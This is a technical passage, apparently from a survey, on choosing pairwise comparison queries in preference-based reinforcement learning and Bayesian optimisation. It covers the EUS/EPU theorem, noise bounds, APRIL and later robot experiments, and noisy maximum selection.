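EUS measures how good a pair is as an offer from which the user takes the option she likes better, while EPU measures how good it is as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010, with a fuller account in 2020, that if the user makes no mistakes, a set of k options (k is 2 for comparisons) with the highest EUS among all sets of that size also has the highest EPU, and the two values are equal. The best question therefore doesn't have to include options that nobody would want.

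The proof rests on one operation. Take any pair (x, y) and work out which behaviour would be best after each answer. Call it x′ if the user picks x and y′ if she picks y. Then replace the pair (x, y) with (x′, y′). The EUS of the new pair is at least as high as the EPU of the old one:

EUS(x′, y′) ≥ EPU(x, y).

To see why, consider a user with any weights w. For the old pair, EPU counts the utility of x′ if she picks x, and the utility of y′ if she picks y. If she instead compares x′ and y′ directly and makes no mistakes, she gets the better of the two, which is at least as good.

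To prove the theorem, let S be the pair with the highest EUS. No pair can have an EPU above EUS(S), because replacing its options would then produce a pair with an EUS above the maximum. EPU is also never lower than EUS, so EPU(S) is at least EUS(S). Therefore EPU(S) equals EUS(S), and no pair has a higher EPU.

In the example, the agent might start with the pair of A and the best so far, which has an EPU of 6.25. If the answer is "A is better", the best choice is B, with an expected utility of 6.67. If the answer is the opposite, no option beats the best so far. The operation therefore replaces A with B, and the new pair has an EUS of 7.5, the highest possible. Repeating the operation until the set stops improving gives the fast local search mentioned above, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration. It can stop at a set that is not the best possible, so the result depends on where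 it starts.

By the theorem, the best offer is always one of the best questions, but a good question can still be a poor offer. An example with four laptops shows this. Two are extreme, one with a fast processor and little battery life and the other with the reverse, and two are moderate. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor who only cares about speed or a traveller who only cares about battery life. The moderate laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering both gives an EUS of only 0.6. Offering the two extreme ones gives 1, since either type of customer finds what she wants. All six pairs are equally good as questions, because the customer's choice from any pair reveals which type she is.

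The theorem holds for utility functions of any form, not only linear ones. It requires that the agent is free to choose both options in the comparison and can finally select any behaviour it asks about. An agent gains nothing from asking about hypothetical behaviours it could never produce, because some pair of real ones makes at least as good a question. Viappiani and Boutilier also prove a version for constraint-based systems that minimise the worst-case loss.

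In a shop, the offer itself matters because the customer may buy what she picks. A robot's user cares only about the policy she gets at the end, not the options she picks along the way. In the robot's case, the theorem is useful because it replaces an infeasible computation with a feasible one.

### What mistakes do to the guarantee

With a constant error rate β below ½, the theorem holds almost unchanged. The best set of at most k options is also the best question with at most k options. The words "at most" are needed because replacing options can produce the same behaviour twice, and because an extra option gives a user who makes mistakes another chance to pick badly.

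The example with 20% mistakes fits this result. Comparing B with the best so far has an EUS of 6.5 and an EPU of 6.6. The best choice is B after the answer "better" and A after "worse", so the operation replaces this pair with A and B. Comparing A with B has an EUS and an EPU of 6.6, the highest values available. The original pair's EUS was lower than its EPU because the best so far was not the best partner for B.

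The argument fails if the error rate depends on the margin. The replacement options may be closer in utility than the original ones, so the user confuses them more often and the new pair can be worth less than the proof requires. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore bound the loss from mistakes. Under the Luce-Shepard model, a user who makes a mistake at a margin z loses z in utility, so her average loss is z/(1 + e^(γz)). This loss is highest at a margin of about 1.28/γ, where she makes a mistake 22% of the time, and it never exceeds 0.279/γ. The highest EUS is therefore within 0.279/γ of the highest EPU. This difference is small for that user, who would pick the better of two options that far apart in utility only 57% of the time.

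### The bound for the ridge model

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues derived the corresponding bound for their own noise model. Under the averaged ridge model, the probability of a mistake at a margin z between 0 and M is

½ − (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

Multiplying by z gives the average loss. With r = z/M for the margin as a share of M, this becomes

loss = (M/2)[r − r²(1 − ln r)].

The loss is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires

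1 − r + 2r ln r = 0.

One solution is r = 1, where mistakes stop and the loss is zero. The other is r ≈ 0.285. Substituting the condition back into the loss simplifies it to M·r(1 − r)/4, which at the second solution is 0.0509M, or about M/19.6.

| Margin as a share of M | Chance of a mistake | Average loss as a share of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.285 | 17.9% | 5.1% |
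| 0.5 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss is the probability of a mistake times the utility lost, so it is greatest at middling margins. At a tiny margin, the user picks the worse behaviour almost half the time, but it is nearly as good as the other one. At a margin close to M, picking the worse one would lose a lot of utility, but she hardly ever does. In between, mistakes are fairly common and lose a fair amount of utility.

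Each weight vector w in the posterior gives the pair its own margin. The expected loss is an average over all of these vectors, so it cannot exceed the loss at the worst margin. Mistakes therefore lower EUS by at most M/19.6 for any pair. The loss reaches this limit only if all the probable weight vectors give the pair a margin of exactly 0.285M, in either direction, which Akrour and colleagues describe as a degenerate case.

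The operation of replacing options also shows that mistakes cannot raise the highest EPU. Together with the theorem for error-free answers, this means that the highest error-free EUS is at least as high as the best EPU under noisy answers. If the agent picks the pair with the highest error-free EUS, allowing for mistakes lowers that pair's EUS by at most M/19.6. The pair's EPU is no lower than its EUS, so it is within M/19.6 of the best possible EPU under noisy answers.

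This result justifies a convenient shortcut, which Akrour and colleagues take in both the 2013 and the 2014 method. When their agent scores a comparison, it proceeds as if the next answer were going to be correct. It still allows for mistakes in all the answers it has already received, because the posterior it averages over includes the noise model. (APRIL had used a rougher approximation of EUS, based on the ranking support vector machine.)

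With M = ½, the value used for the e-puck, the bound is 0.025. This is small compared with the largest possible margin on the grid, about 0.75, but the gain from a single question is small too. After a correct first answer on the grid, the best question compares a run that stays in R with a run that stays in an unvisited cell. If the next answer is sure to be correct, this question raises the agent's expected utility from 0.129 to 0.179, a gain of 0.049. With M = ½, the bound guarantees only about half of that gain, and with M = 1 it rises to 0.051 and guarantees none of it.

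Viappiani and Boutilier's own figures show the same thing for the Luce-Shepard model. In an example with five options and a very unreliable user (γ = 1), the pair with the highest EUS has an EPU of 0.555, and the best question has an EPU of 0.570. The gap of 0.015 is far below the bound of 0.279. But the agent can already expect 0.550 without asking, so asking about the highest-EUS pair gains 0.005, a quarter of what the best question would gain. With a more reliable user (γ = 10), the same pair is best both as an offer and as a question.

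### The same criterion in Bayesian optimisation

EUS later reappeared in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. These methods fit a probabilistic model to the evaluations so far and use it to decide where to evaluate next. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point without assuming the function is linear.

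*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) considers experiments that yield several measurements at once, such as crash tests of a vehicle design. The user cannot write down how she would trade off the measurements, but she can say which of two results she prefers. The method asks her to compare the pair of results that maximises the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))], where g is her unknown utility function and y₁ and y₂ are the two results. This is the same as EUS when the user makes no mistakes, except that the expectation is over a Gaussian process instead of a distribution over weight vectors.

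Lin and colleagues prove that maximising EUBO gives the best possible single question if the user makes no mistakes. For noisy answers, they assume a Gaussian model in which the error on the margin has a standard deviation of √2·λ. The question EUBO chooses is then worth at most 0.43λ less than the best question answered without error. Their proof uses an upper limit on the chance of a mistake. Directly finding the margin where the expected loss is largest, as for the ridge model, lowers the bound to about 0.24λ, and the user errs 23% of the time at that margin. In all three noise models, the expected loss from mistakes is largest when the user gets roughly one answer in five wrong.

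Lin and colleagues tested EUBO with simulated users who picked the worse result 10% of the time. They compared it with random questions and with BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which aims to reduce uncertainty about the utility function, so the comparison bears directly on whether an agent should try to learn the whole function. EUBO did at least as well as the alternatives on the four main problems, but BALD came close when both methods asked only about results that the experiment could plausibly produce. This restriction also seems to have mattered for EUBO. When it could choose from a larger region that included unattainable results, it explored too many of them, and its estimate of the best design got worse.

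*qEUBO* (2023) extends the criterion to questions with q options and uses it to choose the options, without a separate layer of experiments. Its noise bound under the logistic model is Viappiani and Boutilier's, with λ in place of 1/γ. The bound is 0.279λ for pairs and about 0.60λ for four options. Like the ridge-model methods, qEUBO leaves mistakes out of a question's score but accounts for them in the posterior.

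The paper adds a long-run guarantee that the earlier work lacked. Suppose there are finitely many options, no two have the same utility, and the user answers every comparison correctly with probability at least a, where a is a constant above ½. Under a further technical condition, the expected gap in utility between the true best option and the recommended one shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The condition holds, for example, if the differences in utility have a smallest and a largest possible size.

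The proof uses entropy to measure the agent's uncertainty about the user's ranking of the options. Let p be the probability that the current recommendation is not the best option. As long as p is above zero, some option might beat the recommendation, and the highest-scoring pair must then be one whose winner is uncertain. Asking the user to compare that pair reduces the entropy, on average, by at least a fixed multiple of p. The entropy starts finite and cannot fall below zero, so the expected sum of p over all rounds is finite. The expected shortfall is at most a constant times the expected p, so its sum is finite too. Since further answers never increase the expected shortfall, it must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Expected improvement, a popular alternative criterion, lacks this guarantee because it can permanently stop making progress.

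The guarantee is of limited use to an agent that can ask only a few dozen questions. The fixed multiple in the proof gets smaller as the number of options grows and as the smallest difference in utility shrinks relative to the largest. The 4 × 4 grid from 2011 had 6,334 distinct behaviours, and with that many options the proof allows for very slow progress. It also gives no figure for the agent's progress after 30 answers.

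The tests are more informative about shorter runs, though 150 questions is still a lot compared with the robot experiments. They used three artificial functions and three problems based on real data: the design of a car cab, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation that should look like fire. Each run started with random questions, four for every dimension of the problem. When each question offered two options, qEUBO finished ahead of the other methods on every problem except the car cab. It took 7 to 12 seconds on average to choose a question, compared with 13 to 25 for the slowest competitor, which estimates how much an answer would reveal about the location of the maximum. Offering four options at a time reduced the number of questions needed, while going from four to six helped less and less consistently.

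All the answers in these comparisons came from simulated users whose mistakes followed the logistic model that the method assumes. For the animation, people made 100 comparisons between random effects, but a model fitted to their answers was then used to simulate the user. The results therefore show that the criterion finds good options efficiently when the noise model is right, but they do not test it on people whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

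### What looking one step ahead leaves out

EPU scores each question as if it were the last, which is correct when the agent has only one question left. In that case, Viappiani and Boutilier's analysis implies that if the agent asks the best question and the user makes no mistakes, the agent can recommend whichever option she picks. When more questions remain, an answer can also be valuable because of what it allows the agent to ask next, but EPU does not count that value.

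A comparison can have no value when the user's answers are unreliable. Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 5, and a challenger has a 20% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. The agent can choose only between these two, and the user gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. If she says the challenger is better, the probability that it is worth 10 rises to 37%. Its expected utility is then only 3.7, so the agent keeps the best so far. It does the same if she says the challenger is worse. Neither answer changes the agent's choice, so the value of information is zero.

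If the user's mistakes are independent, asking two questions raises the agent's expected utility by 0.13. If she says "better" both times, the probability rises to 58% and the challenger's expected utility to 5.8, so the agent switches. She gives those two answers with a probability of 17%. An agent that maximises EPU still has no reason to ask the first question. It could plan several questions ahead, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows quickly, and Viappiani and Boutilier consider even the one-step value of information infeasible to optimise during an interaction except in simple cases.

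The shortcut of treating the next answer as correct happens to help here. If EUS allows for the 30% error rate, showing the challenger scores 4.5, less than the 5 the agent already has. Under error-free EUS, showing the challenger scores 6, so the agent shows it and gets the first of the two answers it needs.

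## Finding the behaviour to show, and how many comparisons it took

Expected utility of selection (EUS) scores a behaviour, but the agent can only choose a policy and see what behaviour it produces. A recommender system doesn't have this problem, because it has the features of every item in its catalogue. A robot would have to work backwards from a particular behaviour to the policy parameters that produce it, which Akrour and colleagues consider even harder in reinforcement learning than in general.

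The agent can still score a policy by averaging over its runs. If b is the best so far and u is a run of policy π, the score for a user who makes no mistakes is

EUS(π) = E_u[ E_w[ max(w·u, w·b) ] ].

The inner average is over weight vectors and the outer one over runs. The agent must compute both for every policy it considers, and a neural network with hundreds of weights can produce a very large number of policies.

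Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli avoid this search in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) by keeping a posterior over the policy parameters themselves. Their agent can draw a promising policy straight from the posterior. But Akrour and colleagues point out that every update takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to simulate many runs of a policy to see how closely they resemble the two that the user compared. Akrour's group kept the posterior over w and looked for ways to find a high-scoring policy with less computation.

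### APRIL's two support vector machines

A challenger's run u divides the version space of weight vectors into a part where u beats b and a part where it loses. The exact score depends on the average weight vector in each part and on how probable each part is. APRIL estimates these quantities in four steps:

1. Add the answer "u is better than b" to the answers already received and train a ranking support vector machine on all of them. Its solution, w⁺, stands in for the average of the part where u wins.
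2. Replace the added answer with "b is better than u" and train again. This solution, w⁻, stands in for the average of the part where u loses.
3. Weight each solution by 1/F, where F is the value of the objective that the support vector machine has minimised, ½‖w‖² plus the penalty for slack.
4. Repeat for several runs of the policy and average the results.

The approximate score is therefore

AEUS(π) = E_u[ (w⁺·u)/F(w⁺) + (w⁻·b)/F(w⁻) ].

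The support vector machine finds roughly the centre of the largest ball that fits into each part. This centre is close to the average if the part is compact, but can be far from it if the part is long and thin. The weight 1/F is a rougher substitute. If the added answer fits badly with the earlier ones, few weight vectors agree with all of them, and the support vector machine needs a long w or a lot of slack. This makes F large, so the part gets little weight.

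Unlike probabilities, the two weights don't add up to one. If there is no slack, F is ½‖w‖², and each term simplifies to 2/‖w‖ times the utility under w scaled to length one. Since 1/‖w‖ is the gap that the support vector machine leaves between the winner and loser of the closest pair, a challenger can score well simply because it differs a lot from the best so far.

On the 25-cell grid, after the first answer, the exact EUS is almost the same for a run that stays in R, next to the goal (0.130), and a run that stays in an unvisited cell (0.123). With APRIL's C = 100, their approximate scores are 0.80 and 1.21, so an agent using the approximation would try the unvisited cell first. That happens to be useful on this grid, but the preference for novelty comes from the approximation, not from the user's answers.

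Akrour and his co-authors tested the approximation on random points instead of policies. They drew a hidden weight vector at random and generated 1,000 points in a space of 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. The absolute values of each point's coordinates added up to one, much as shares of time do. In each round, the program picked the point with the highest approximate score, and a simulated user compared it with the best point so far. They repeated this 101 times and measured the true utility of the best point after each comparison.

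They compared the approximation with an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, with random choice, and with a rule that picked the unused point with the largest single coordinate. The approximation stayed close to the sampled estimate and got worse only gradually as the number of dimensions grew. But the sampled estimate also became less accurate, so their agreement at 100 dimensions is weaker evidence for the approximation than their agreement at 10. Random choice caught up as the number of dimensions increased.

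The largest-coordinate rule did surprisingly well in the first rounds, especially in few dimensions, although it ignored the user's answers. One likely reason is that a point concentrated in one coordinate is a longer vector than a point spread over many, so its utility varies more across possible weight vectors. Showing such a point is useful at the start because it could be much better than the best so far, and the user can reject it if it is worse.

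The calculation takes more work for policies, because the agent has to run each candidate several times and train two support vector machines for each run. In one of APRIL's tests, Akrour and colleagues averaged over 11 runs, so each policy required 22 support vector machines. They also note that the approximation has none of the guarantees of EUS.

### Searching with one weight vector at a time

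The methods of 2013 and 2014 estimate the average over w from weighted samples, so they no longer need the support vector machines. What remains is the search for a policy. Standard reinforcement learning can maximise w·u for any fixed w, but it cannot directly maximise EUS, because the larger of two utilities is not a sum of rewards for single states. Akrour and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a series of ordinary ones:

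1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Treat it as a reward and find the best policy for it.
3. Compute the average run of this policy, ū.
4. Average all the weight vectors under which ū beats the best so far, each weighted by its posterior probability. Use the result as the next reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score stops rising.
6. Start again from another draw and, after all the restarts, keep the policy with the highest score.

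The fourth step directs the search towards users who might want the challenger. A user who prefers the best so far to ū keeps what she has, so it makes no difference how bad ū is for her. The agent can therefore ignore the weight vectors of such users and improve the policy for the rest.

The same reasoning shows why the score never falls. Let W be the set of weight vectors under which the current average run ū beats b. The current score is

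∫_W (w·ū) p(w) dw + ∫_{outside W} (w·b) p(w) dw.

The next policy is the one with the highest average utility over W. Let v be its average run. Replacing ū with v in the first integral cannot lower its value, because v has the highest average utility over these weight vectors. The new sum assumes that the user picks v for every w in W and b for every other w. The score of v uses the better of the two under each w, so it is at least as large as this sum.

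The search can still stop at a policy that isn't the best. Suppose three hypotheses about the user are equally likely, the best so far is worth 5 under each of them, and the agent has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Utility under hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | EUS against the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6.33 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6.67 |
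| D | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.67 |

If the agent draws hypothesis 1, it finds A, which beats the best so far only under that hypothesis, so the search stops. If it draws hypothesis 3, it finds D, and the search stops there too. If it draws hypothesis 2, it finds C, which also beats the best so far under hypothesis 1. Averaging over hypotheses 1 and 2 then leads the agent to B, the best of the four. B is not the best policy under any single hypothesis, so the agent can find it only by averaging.

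This is why the procedure needs restarts. The 2013 experiments used 50 restarts. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues used 10, each taking fewer than ten rounds. The procedure adapts the query iteration of Viappiani and Boutilier, but it keeps the best behaviour so far instead of replacing both options, and it adds a reinforcement learning problem to each round.

Using the average run makes the computation manageable but ignores variation between runs. If a policy's runs are worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the best so far is worth 5, the user will keep the better of the two and end up with a run worth 7.5 on average. But the policy's average run is worth only 5, so the score shows no benefit in showing this policy. In general, a score based on the average run is a lower bound on the true score, and it comes close when runs are long enough for chance to even out. Ignoring variation also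 has an advantage, because the policy the agent finally returns will earn only its average.

The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for each reward. This assumption failed on the simulated bicycle, where least-squares policy iteration, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded transitions, did not produce a decent controller for the estimated utility. Akrour and colleagues therefore switched to CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that repeatedly varies a set of parameters and keeps what works.

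The algorithms for discrete states also assume that a run never ends, but the user sees only a limited number of steps. This difference matters little for the e-puck, because with γ = 0.95, the 80 steps of a run carry about 98% of the total discounted weight.

### Fifteen comparisons in place of a demonstration

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two problems and compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which received a complete expert run at the start. In *mountain car*, an underpowered car has to build up speed in a valley to reach the top of a hill. In the cancer problem, the agent sets a drug dose for each of 12 months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. The policies were small neural networks with 37 weights for the car and 397 for the drug dose.

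The users were programs that applied a fixed rule and never answered wrongly. For the car, the program chose the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. For the patient, it chose the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. Random variation in the patient's response made the runs unpredictable, but it did not affect how the program compared them.

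On both problems, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons, averaged over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning needed two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on mountain car, but these rounds are not comparable with APRIL's because they require no input from the user after the expert's demonstration. The experiment shows that about 15 one-bit answers could replace one complete demonstration.

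The mountain car result probably overstates APRIL's advantage over inverse reinforcement learning somewhat. A run ended as soon as the car reached the top, so the description of the run never included the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore had to express the task as a penalty on every other state, and Akrour and colleagues attribute its slower progress to this lack of suitable features. CMA-ES, applied directly to the network weights, did not catch up on either problem within the comparisons allowed.

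The count of fifteen also applies only when the user makes no mistakes. It supports APRIL's way of choosing questions but doesn't show how many more APRIL would need with a user who sometimes answers wrongly.

### From two comparisons to thirty

The later methods faced a wider range of tasks, and the number of comparisons varied widely.

| Task | Year | Who answered | Repetitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
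| e-puck reaches another robot | 2013 | The authors | 5 | Goal reached after 5 comparisons |
| Grid with 25 cells, early version | 2013 | A program | 41 | 75% of runs successful after 60 |
| Grid with 25 cells | 2014 | A program that made mistakes | 21 | About 30 comparisons |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2014 | A program that made mistakes | 48 | About 2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 2014 | A program that made mistakes | 21 | About 15 |
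| Nao robot, 13 states | 2014 | Not stated | 5 | About 10 |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 2014 | Not stated | 5 | About 24 |

On the grid, the 2014 version succeeded after about half as many answers as the early version. In the early version, Akrour and colleagues drew the sample weight vectors once and never replaced them, and they suspected that too few useful samples remained after a while. They also blamed the simulated user's rule, which preferred the run that reached the goal first but gave no credit for staying there, and the agent kept exploring late in training. The 2014 version replaced samples that were no longer useful and gave the simulated user a utility that rewarded time spent at the goal. Since both things changed, we can't tell from the experiments which helped more.

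Even 30 comparisons is a lot for a grid with 25 cells. If the agent only had to identify the goal cell, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough. Akrour and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the features, which don't record which cells are neighbours.

Balancing the pole is the opposite case. The agent described each run with nine features, each measuring how long the pole stayed near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to upright, and the agent only had to discover that its feature was worth more than the others. Two one-bit answers can distinguish at most four cases, so most of the information the agent needed was already in the features and in its model of how the pole moves.

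Akrour and colleagues estimated that model from 33,000 recorded transitions for the pole and 1,000 each for the grid and the Nao. For the bicycle, the agent used a simulator, and the e-puck received a finished table of transition probabilities. The user saw none of this, and the comparison counts in the table measure only the user's effort. They leave out the time a robot needs when it has to collect the data itself.

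The Nao robot had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. Each run lasted ten actions, and the robot had three actions to choose from. The shortest way to the target took five actions in the version with 13 states and all ten in the version with 20, where a single wasted action meant missing the target. The average number of comparisons rose from 10 in the smaller version to 24 in the larger. These averages are rough, since each comes from five repetitions, but the increase fits the idea that a task gets harder when few runs come near the goal.

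The figure of 15 for the bicycle applies when the noise limit M is 1 for both the simulated user and the agent. The paper calls this low noise, though on the grid M = 1 was the setting for the least reliable user. Performance on the bicycle declined gradually as the noise increased.

### Fewer questions about longer runs

Programming by Feedback reports that Wilson and colleagues' method needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. Wilson and colleagues plot reward against the number of questions but don't state either figure in their text. By these figures, Akrour's method needed less than a seventh as many questions for the pole and three quarters as many for the bicycle. However, the two papers used different kinds of questions and different versions of the tasks.

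Wilson and colleagues show the user two short clips that begin in the same state. Their simulated user has a good policy in mind and picks the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done. Its mistakes follow the Gaussian model, so it makes more of them when the clips are hard to tell apart. The agent needs a simulator that can start in any state, and someone has to specify which starting states are worth asking about. In the bicycle task, Wilson and colleagues chose states close to balance, because in most other states no policy can prevent a fall.

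The method with more questions may well have required less viewing time. Its clips of the pole lasted 10 or 20 steps (the paper gives both figures), so 15 questions with two clips each add up to at most 600 steps. In Programming by Feedback, a run of the pole lasted up to 3,000 steps, so the first run and two challengers could take 9,000 steps, 15 times as many. For the bicycle, 20 questions about pairs of 300-step clips come to 12,000 steps, while a single successful run in Programming by Feedback lasted 30,000. A person would hardly watch all of that run, but would have to watch long enough to see that the bicycle stayed up.

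The tasks also differed. For the pole, Wilson and colleagues used four state variables and required the cart to stay near the middle of its track, while Akrour and colleagues used only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Akrour's bicycle task was the more complex one, however, because the agent could set the force on the handlebars and the rider's position to any value in a range, while Wilson's agent chose between five fixed actions.

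Akrour and colleagues attribute their lower number of comparisons to the space in which the agent learns. A utility over behaviour features has a fifth as many parameters as Wilson's policy, so fewer answers should determine it. This is plausible and agrees with the 2011 maze experiment, where behaviour features also worked better than network parameters. The comparison with Wilson and colleagues can't confirm it, because the length of the runs, the starting states and the actions also differed.

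The counts also don't show how much the choice of questions contributed. Wilson and colleagues tested random questions too, and found that the benefit of choosing questions depended on the task. On mountain car, more than 500 random questions were needed to match 50 chosen for their expected effect on the posterior. On the bicycle, random questions did almost as well as chosen ones, since good and bad policies were easy to tell apart from the starting states provided. In a third task, swinging a two-jointed robot into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. Programming by Feedback doesn't test random questions, so its result of 15 comparisons on the bicycle could be due more to the features and the optimiser than to EUS.

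The same caution applies to the contrast with neural reward models. Akrour gives a figure of 500 or more answers for current deep methods, which is about 17 times the number for the grid, 33 times the number for the bicycle and 250 times the number for the pole. But a neural reward model has to learn from the answers which aspects of a run matter, whereas the pole-balancing agent started with nine suitable features and the e-puck with 16 states that its designers had defined by hand. APRIL is a better comparison in this respect because its agent can build its own features, but its 15 comparisons came from users who never made a mistake.

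## Keeping the best behaviour so far as one side of every comparison

Each comparison in APRIL and its successors pairs one new behaviour with the best so far, which the user has already seen. An agent could instead show two new behaviours in every round. Akrour and colleagues call that design "oblivious", because the user doesn't need to remember earlier rounds, and they call their own design "non-oblivious".

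### Half the viewing and a smaller search

A user who makes 30 comparisons, each between two new behaviours, has to watch 60 runs. If she compares each new run with the best so far, she watches 31. With a physical robot, this also nearly halves the number of times someone has to carry it back to its starting position.

The agent's search shrinks even more. The 4 × 4 grid from 2011 allows 6,334 distinct behaviours, so an agent with a fixed reference has at most 6,333 challengers to consider, compared with about 20 million pairs if it could choose both sides.

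But the user has to remember the best so far, which she may have watched many rounds ago. The experiments on the grid, the pole and the bicycle do not test this requirement, because they replaced users with programs that had perfect recall. A fading memory would add random errors, which a noise model can handle. Remembering the old run as better than it was would do more harm, because the user would reject every new run whose real advantage was smaller than her overestimate. Asking her again would produce the same wrong answer. Replaying the best so far would help, but it would use up some of the saved viewing time.

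### What a free choice of both behaviours would add

The best pair to show may not include the best behaviour so far. In the laptop example from Viappiani and Boutilier, the two extreme laptops together have an EUS of 1. If the pair has to include one of the moderate laptops, which have the highest expected utility, its EUS is at most 0.8.

A property called submodularity limits this loss. It means that adding an option to a larger set helps no more than adding it to a smaller one. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) noted that the choice of a recommendation set has this property, and Akrour and colleagues used it to defend their design. If the agent first picks the behaviour with the highest expected utility and then its best partner, the pair achieves at least 75% of the highest possible value when the user makes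 no mistakes.

To see where the 75% comes from, let b be the fixed behaviour, let p and q be the best pair, and let V be their EUS. For any weights w, the amount by which the better of p and q exceeds b is at most the amount by which p exceeds b plus the amount by which q exceeds b, where a behaviour worse than b counts as zero. Averaging over the posterior gives

V − EU(b) ≤ [EUS(b, p) − EU(b)] + [EUS(b, q) − EU(b)].

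At least one of the two terms on the right must be half the left side or more. The best challenger y therefore satisfies

EUS(b, y) ≥ ½[EU(b) + V].

This holds for any b. Reaching 75% also requires that no utility is negative and that b has the highest expected utility. The larger of two non-negative utilities is at most their sum, so V is at most twice the highest expected utility. EU(b) is therefore at least V/2, and the right side is at least ¾V.

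The gamble from the discussion of EUS shows that the figure cannot be improved. The best so far was worth 5 under both hypotheses, and challenger B was worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second. If a challenger C, worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, replaces challenger A, showing either B or C against the best so far has an EUS of 7.5, and showing B against C has an EUS of 10. The agent already had 5, so the fixed reference halves the gain from the question, from 5 to 2.5. Subtracting 5 from every utility changes no comparison, but it changes the scores to 2.5 and 5, so the first is only 50% of the second. The guarantee therefore depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the robot methods, weights can be negative, so utilities can be too.

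The best so far also meets the other assumption only roughly. Akrour and his co-authors argue that it has a high expected utility because the posterior concentrates on weights that rank it above everything else the user has seen. But a behaviour she has not seen can still have a higher expected utility. After the first correct answer on the 25-cell grid, the best so far has an expected utility of 0.052, while a run that stays in R, next to the goal, has 0.129. Pairing the best so far with its best challenger gives an EUS of 0.130, 73% of the 0.179 that the best pair achieves.

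Fixing one side of the comparison can also lead the agent to show the wrong challenger. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the pair with the highest EUS is also the best question, but their theorem applies only when the agent can choose both options. On the grid, the challenger with the highest EUS against the best so far is the run in R, but the agent already expects the user to prefer it with 94% probability. If the answer is certain to be correct, asking raises the agent's expected utility by only 0.013. A run in an unvisited cell has a slightly lower EUS, but showing it would raise expected utility by 0.043, close to the 0.049 from the best pair. Most of the loss here comes from choosing the challenger by EUS, and the agent makes up for it by trying an unvisited cell one round later.

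Simulations by Viappiani and Boutilier suggest that fixing one side of the comparison often makes the questions only slightly less useful. They tested a strategy for constraint-based recommender systems that always compares the current recommendation with the option that would beat it by the most under any weights still possible. On 187 rental flats, this strategy reduced the worst-case loss about as well as the best unrestricted pair and took 0.7 seconds per question instead of 38. On randomly generated configuration problems, the unrestricted pair did better for about the first 30 questions, but the simpler strategy did better after that. However, the simulated users made no mistakes, and the fixed side was the system's current recommendation, which need not be the option that won the last comparison.

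Akrour and colleagues describe the loss as limited in their own design. They leave it to future work to bound that loss and to compare the two designs experimentally.

### Twenty challengers and one wrong answer in ten

The best behaviour has to win every comparison to remain the reference. Suppose it is compared with 20 worse behaviours, and the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, however much worse the other behaviour is. The best behaviour then remains the reference with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

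The agent can improve its chances by repeating each question. A majority of three answers is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five 99.1%. The agent can also repeat a question until one behaviour has won two or three more comparisons than the other. The average numbers of answers in the table are for an agent that stops as soon as a result is settled.

| Rule for each comparison | Best behaviour survives all 20 | Average number of answers |
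|---|---|---|
| One answer | 12% | 20 |
| Majority of three | 57% | 44 |
| Lead of two | 78% | 49 |
| Majority of five | 84% | 66 |
| Lead of three | 97% | 75 |

Reliable survival thus takes more than three times as many answers, too many for a user who will give only a few dozen. The calculation also assumes that mistakes on repeated questions are independent. That assumption fails if the user misremembers the reference or cares about something the features leave out.

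The first line is somewhat too pessimistic for a typical run, because the best behaviour may not be there from the start. If it is equally likely to appear at any point among the 21 behaviours, it has a 38% chance of being the reference at the end.

In computer science, this is studied as the problem of finding a maximum with noisy comparisons. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) describes a procedure that makes n − 1 comparisons in a row among n items. To keep the total risk of error below δ, the procedure limits the risk in each comparison to δ/(n − 1). It must therefore repeat each comparison more times as n grows, and the total number of answers grows in proportion to n log(n/δ). The paper's own method includes a tournament and needs fewer answers.

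A knockout tournament helps because the best behaviour plays fewer matches. With 21 behaviours, it plays at most five, so even with one answer per match it has at least a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of winning the tournament. The tournament takes 20 comparisons, the same number as when the best behaviour was the permanent reference and had a 12% chance of winning. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) improves on this by repeating comparisons more often in later rounds, when few pairs remain. For a fixed risk of error, the number of answers then grows in proportion to the number of behaviours. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) gives an algorithm with the same rate of growth for a one-in-three risk of error.

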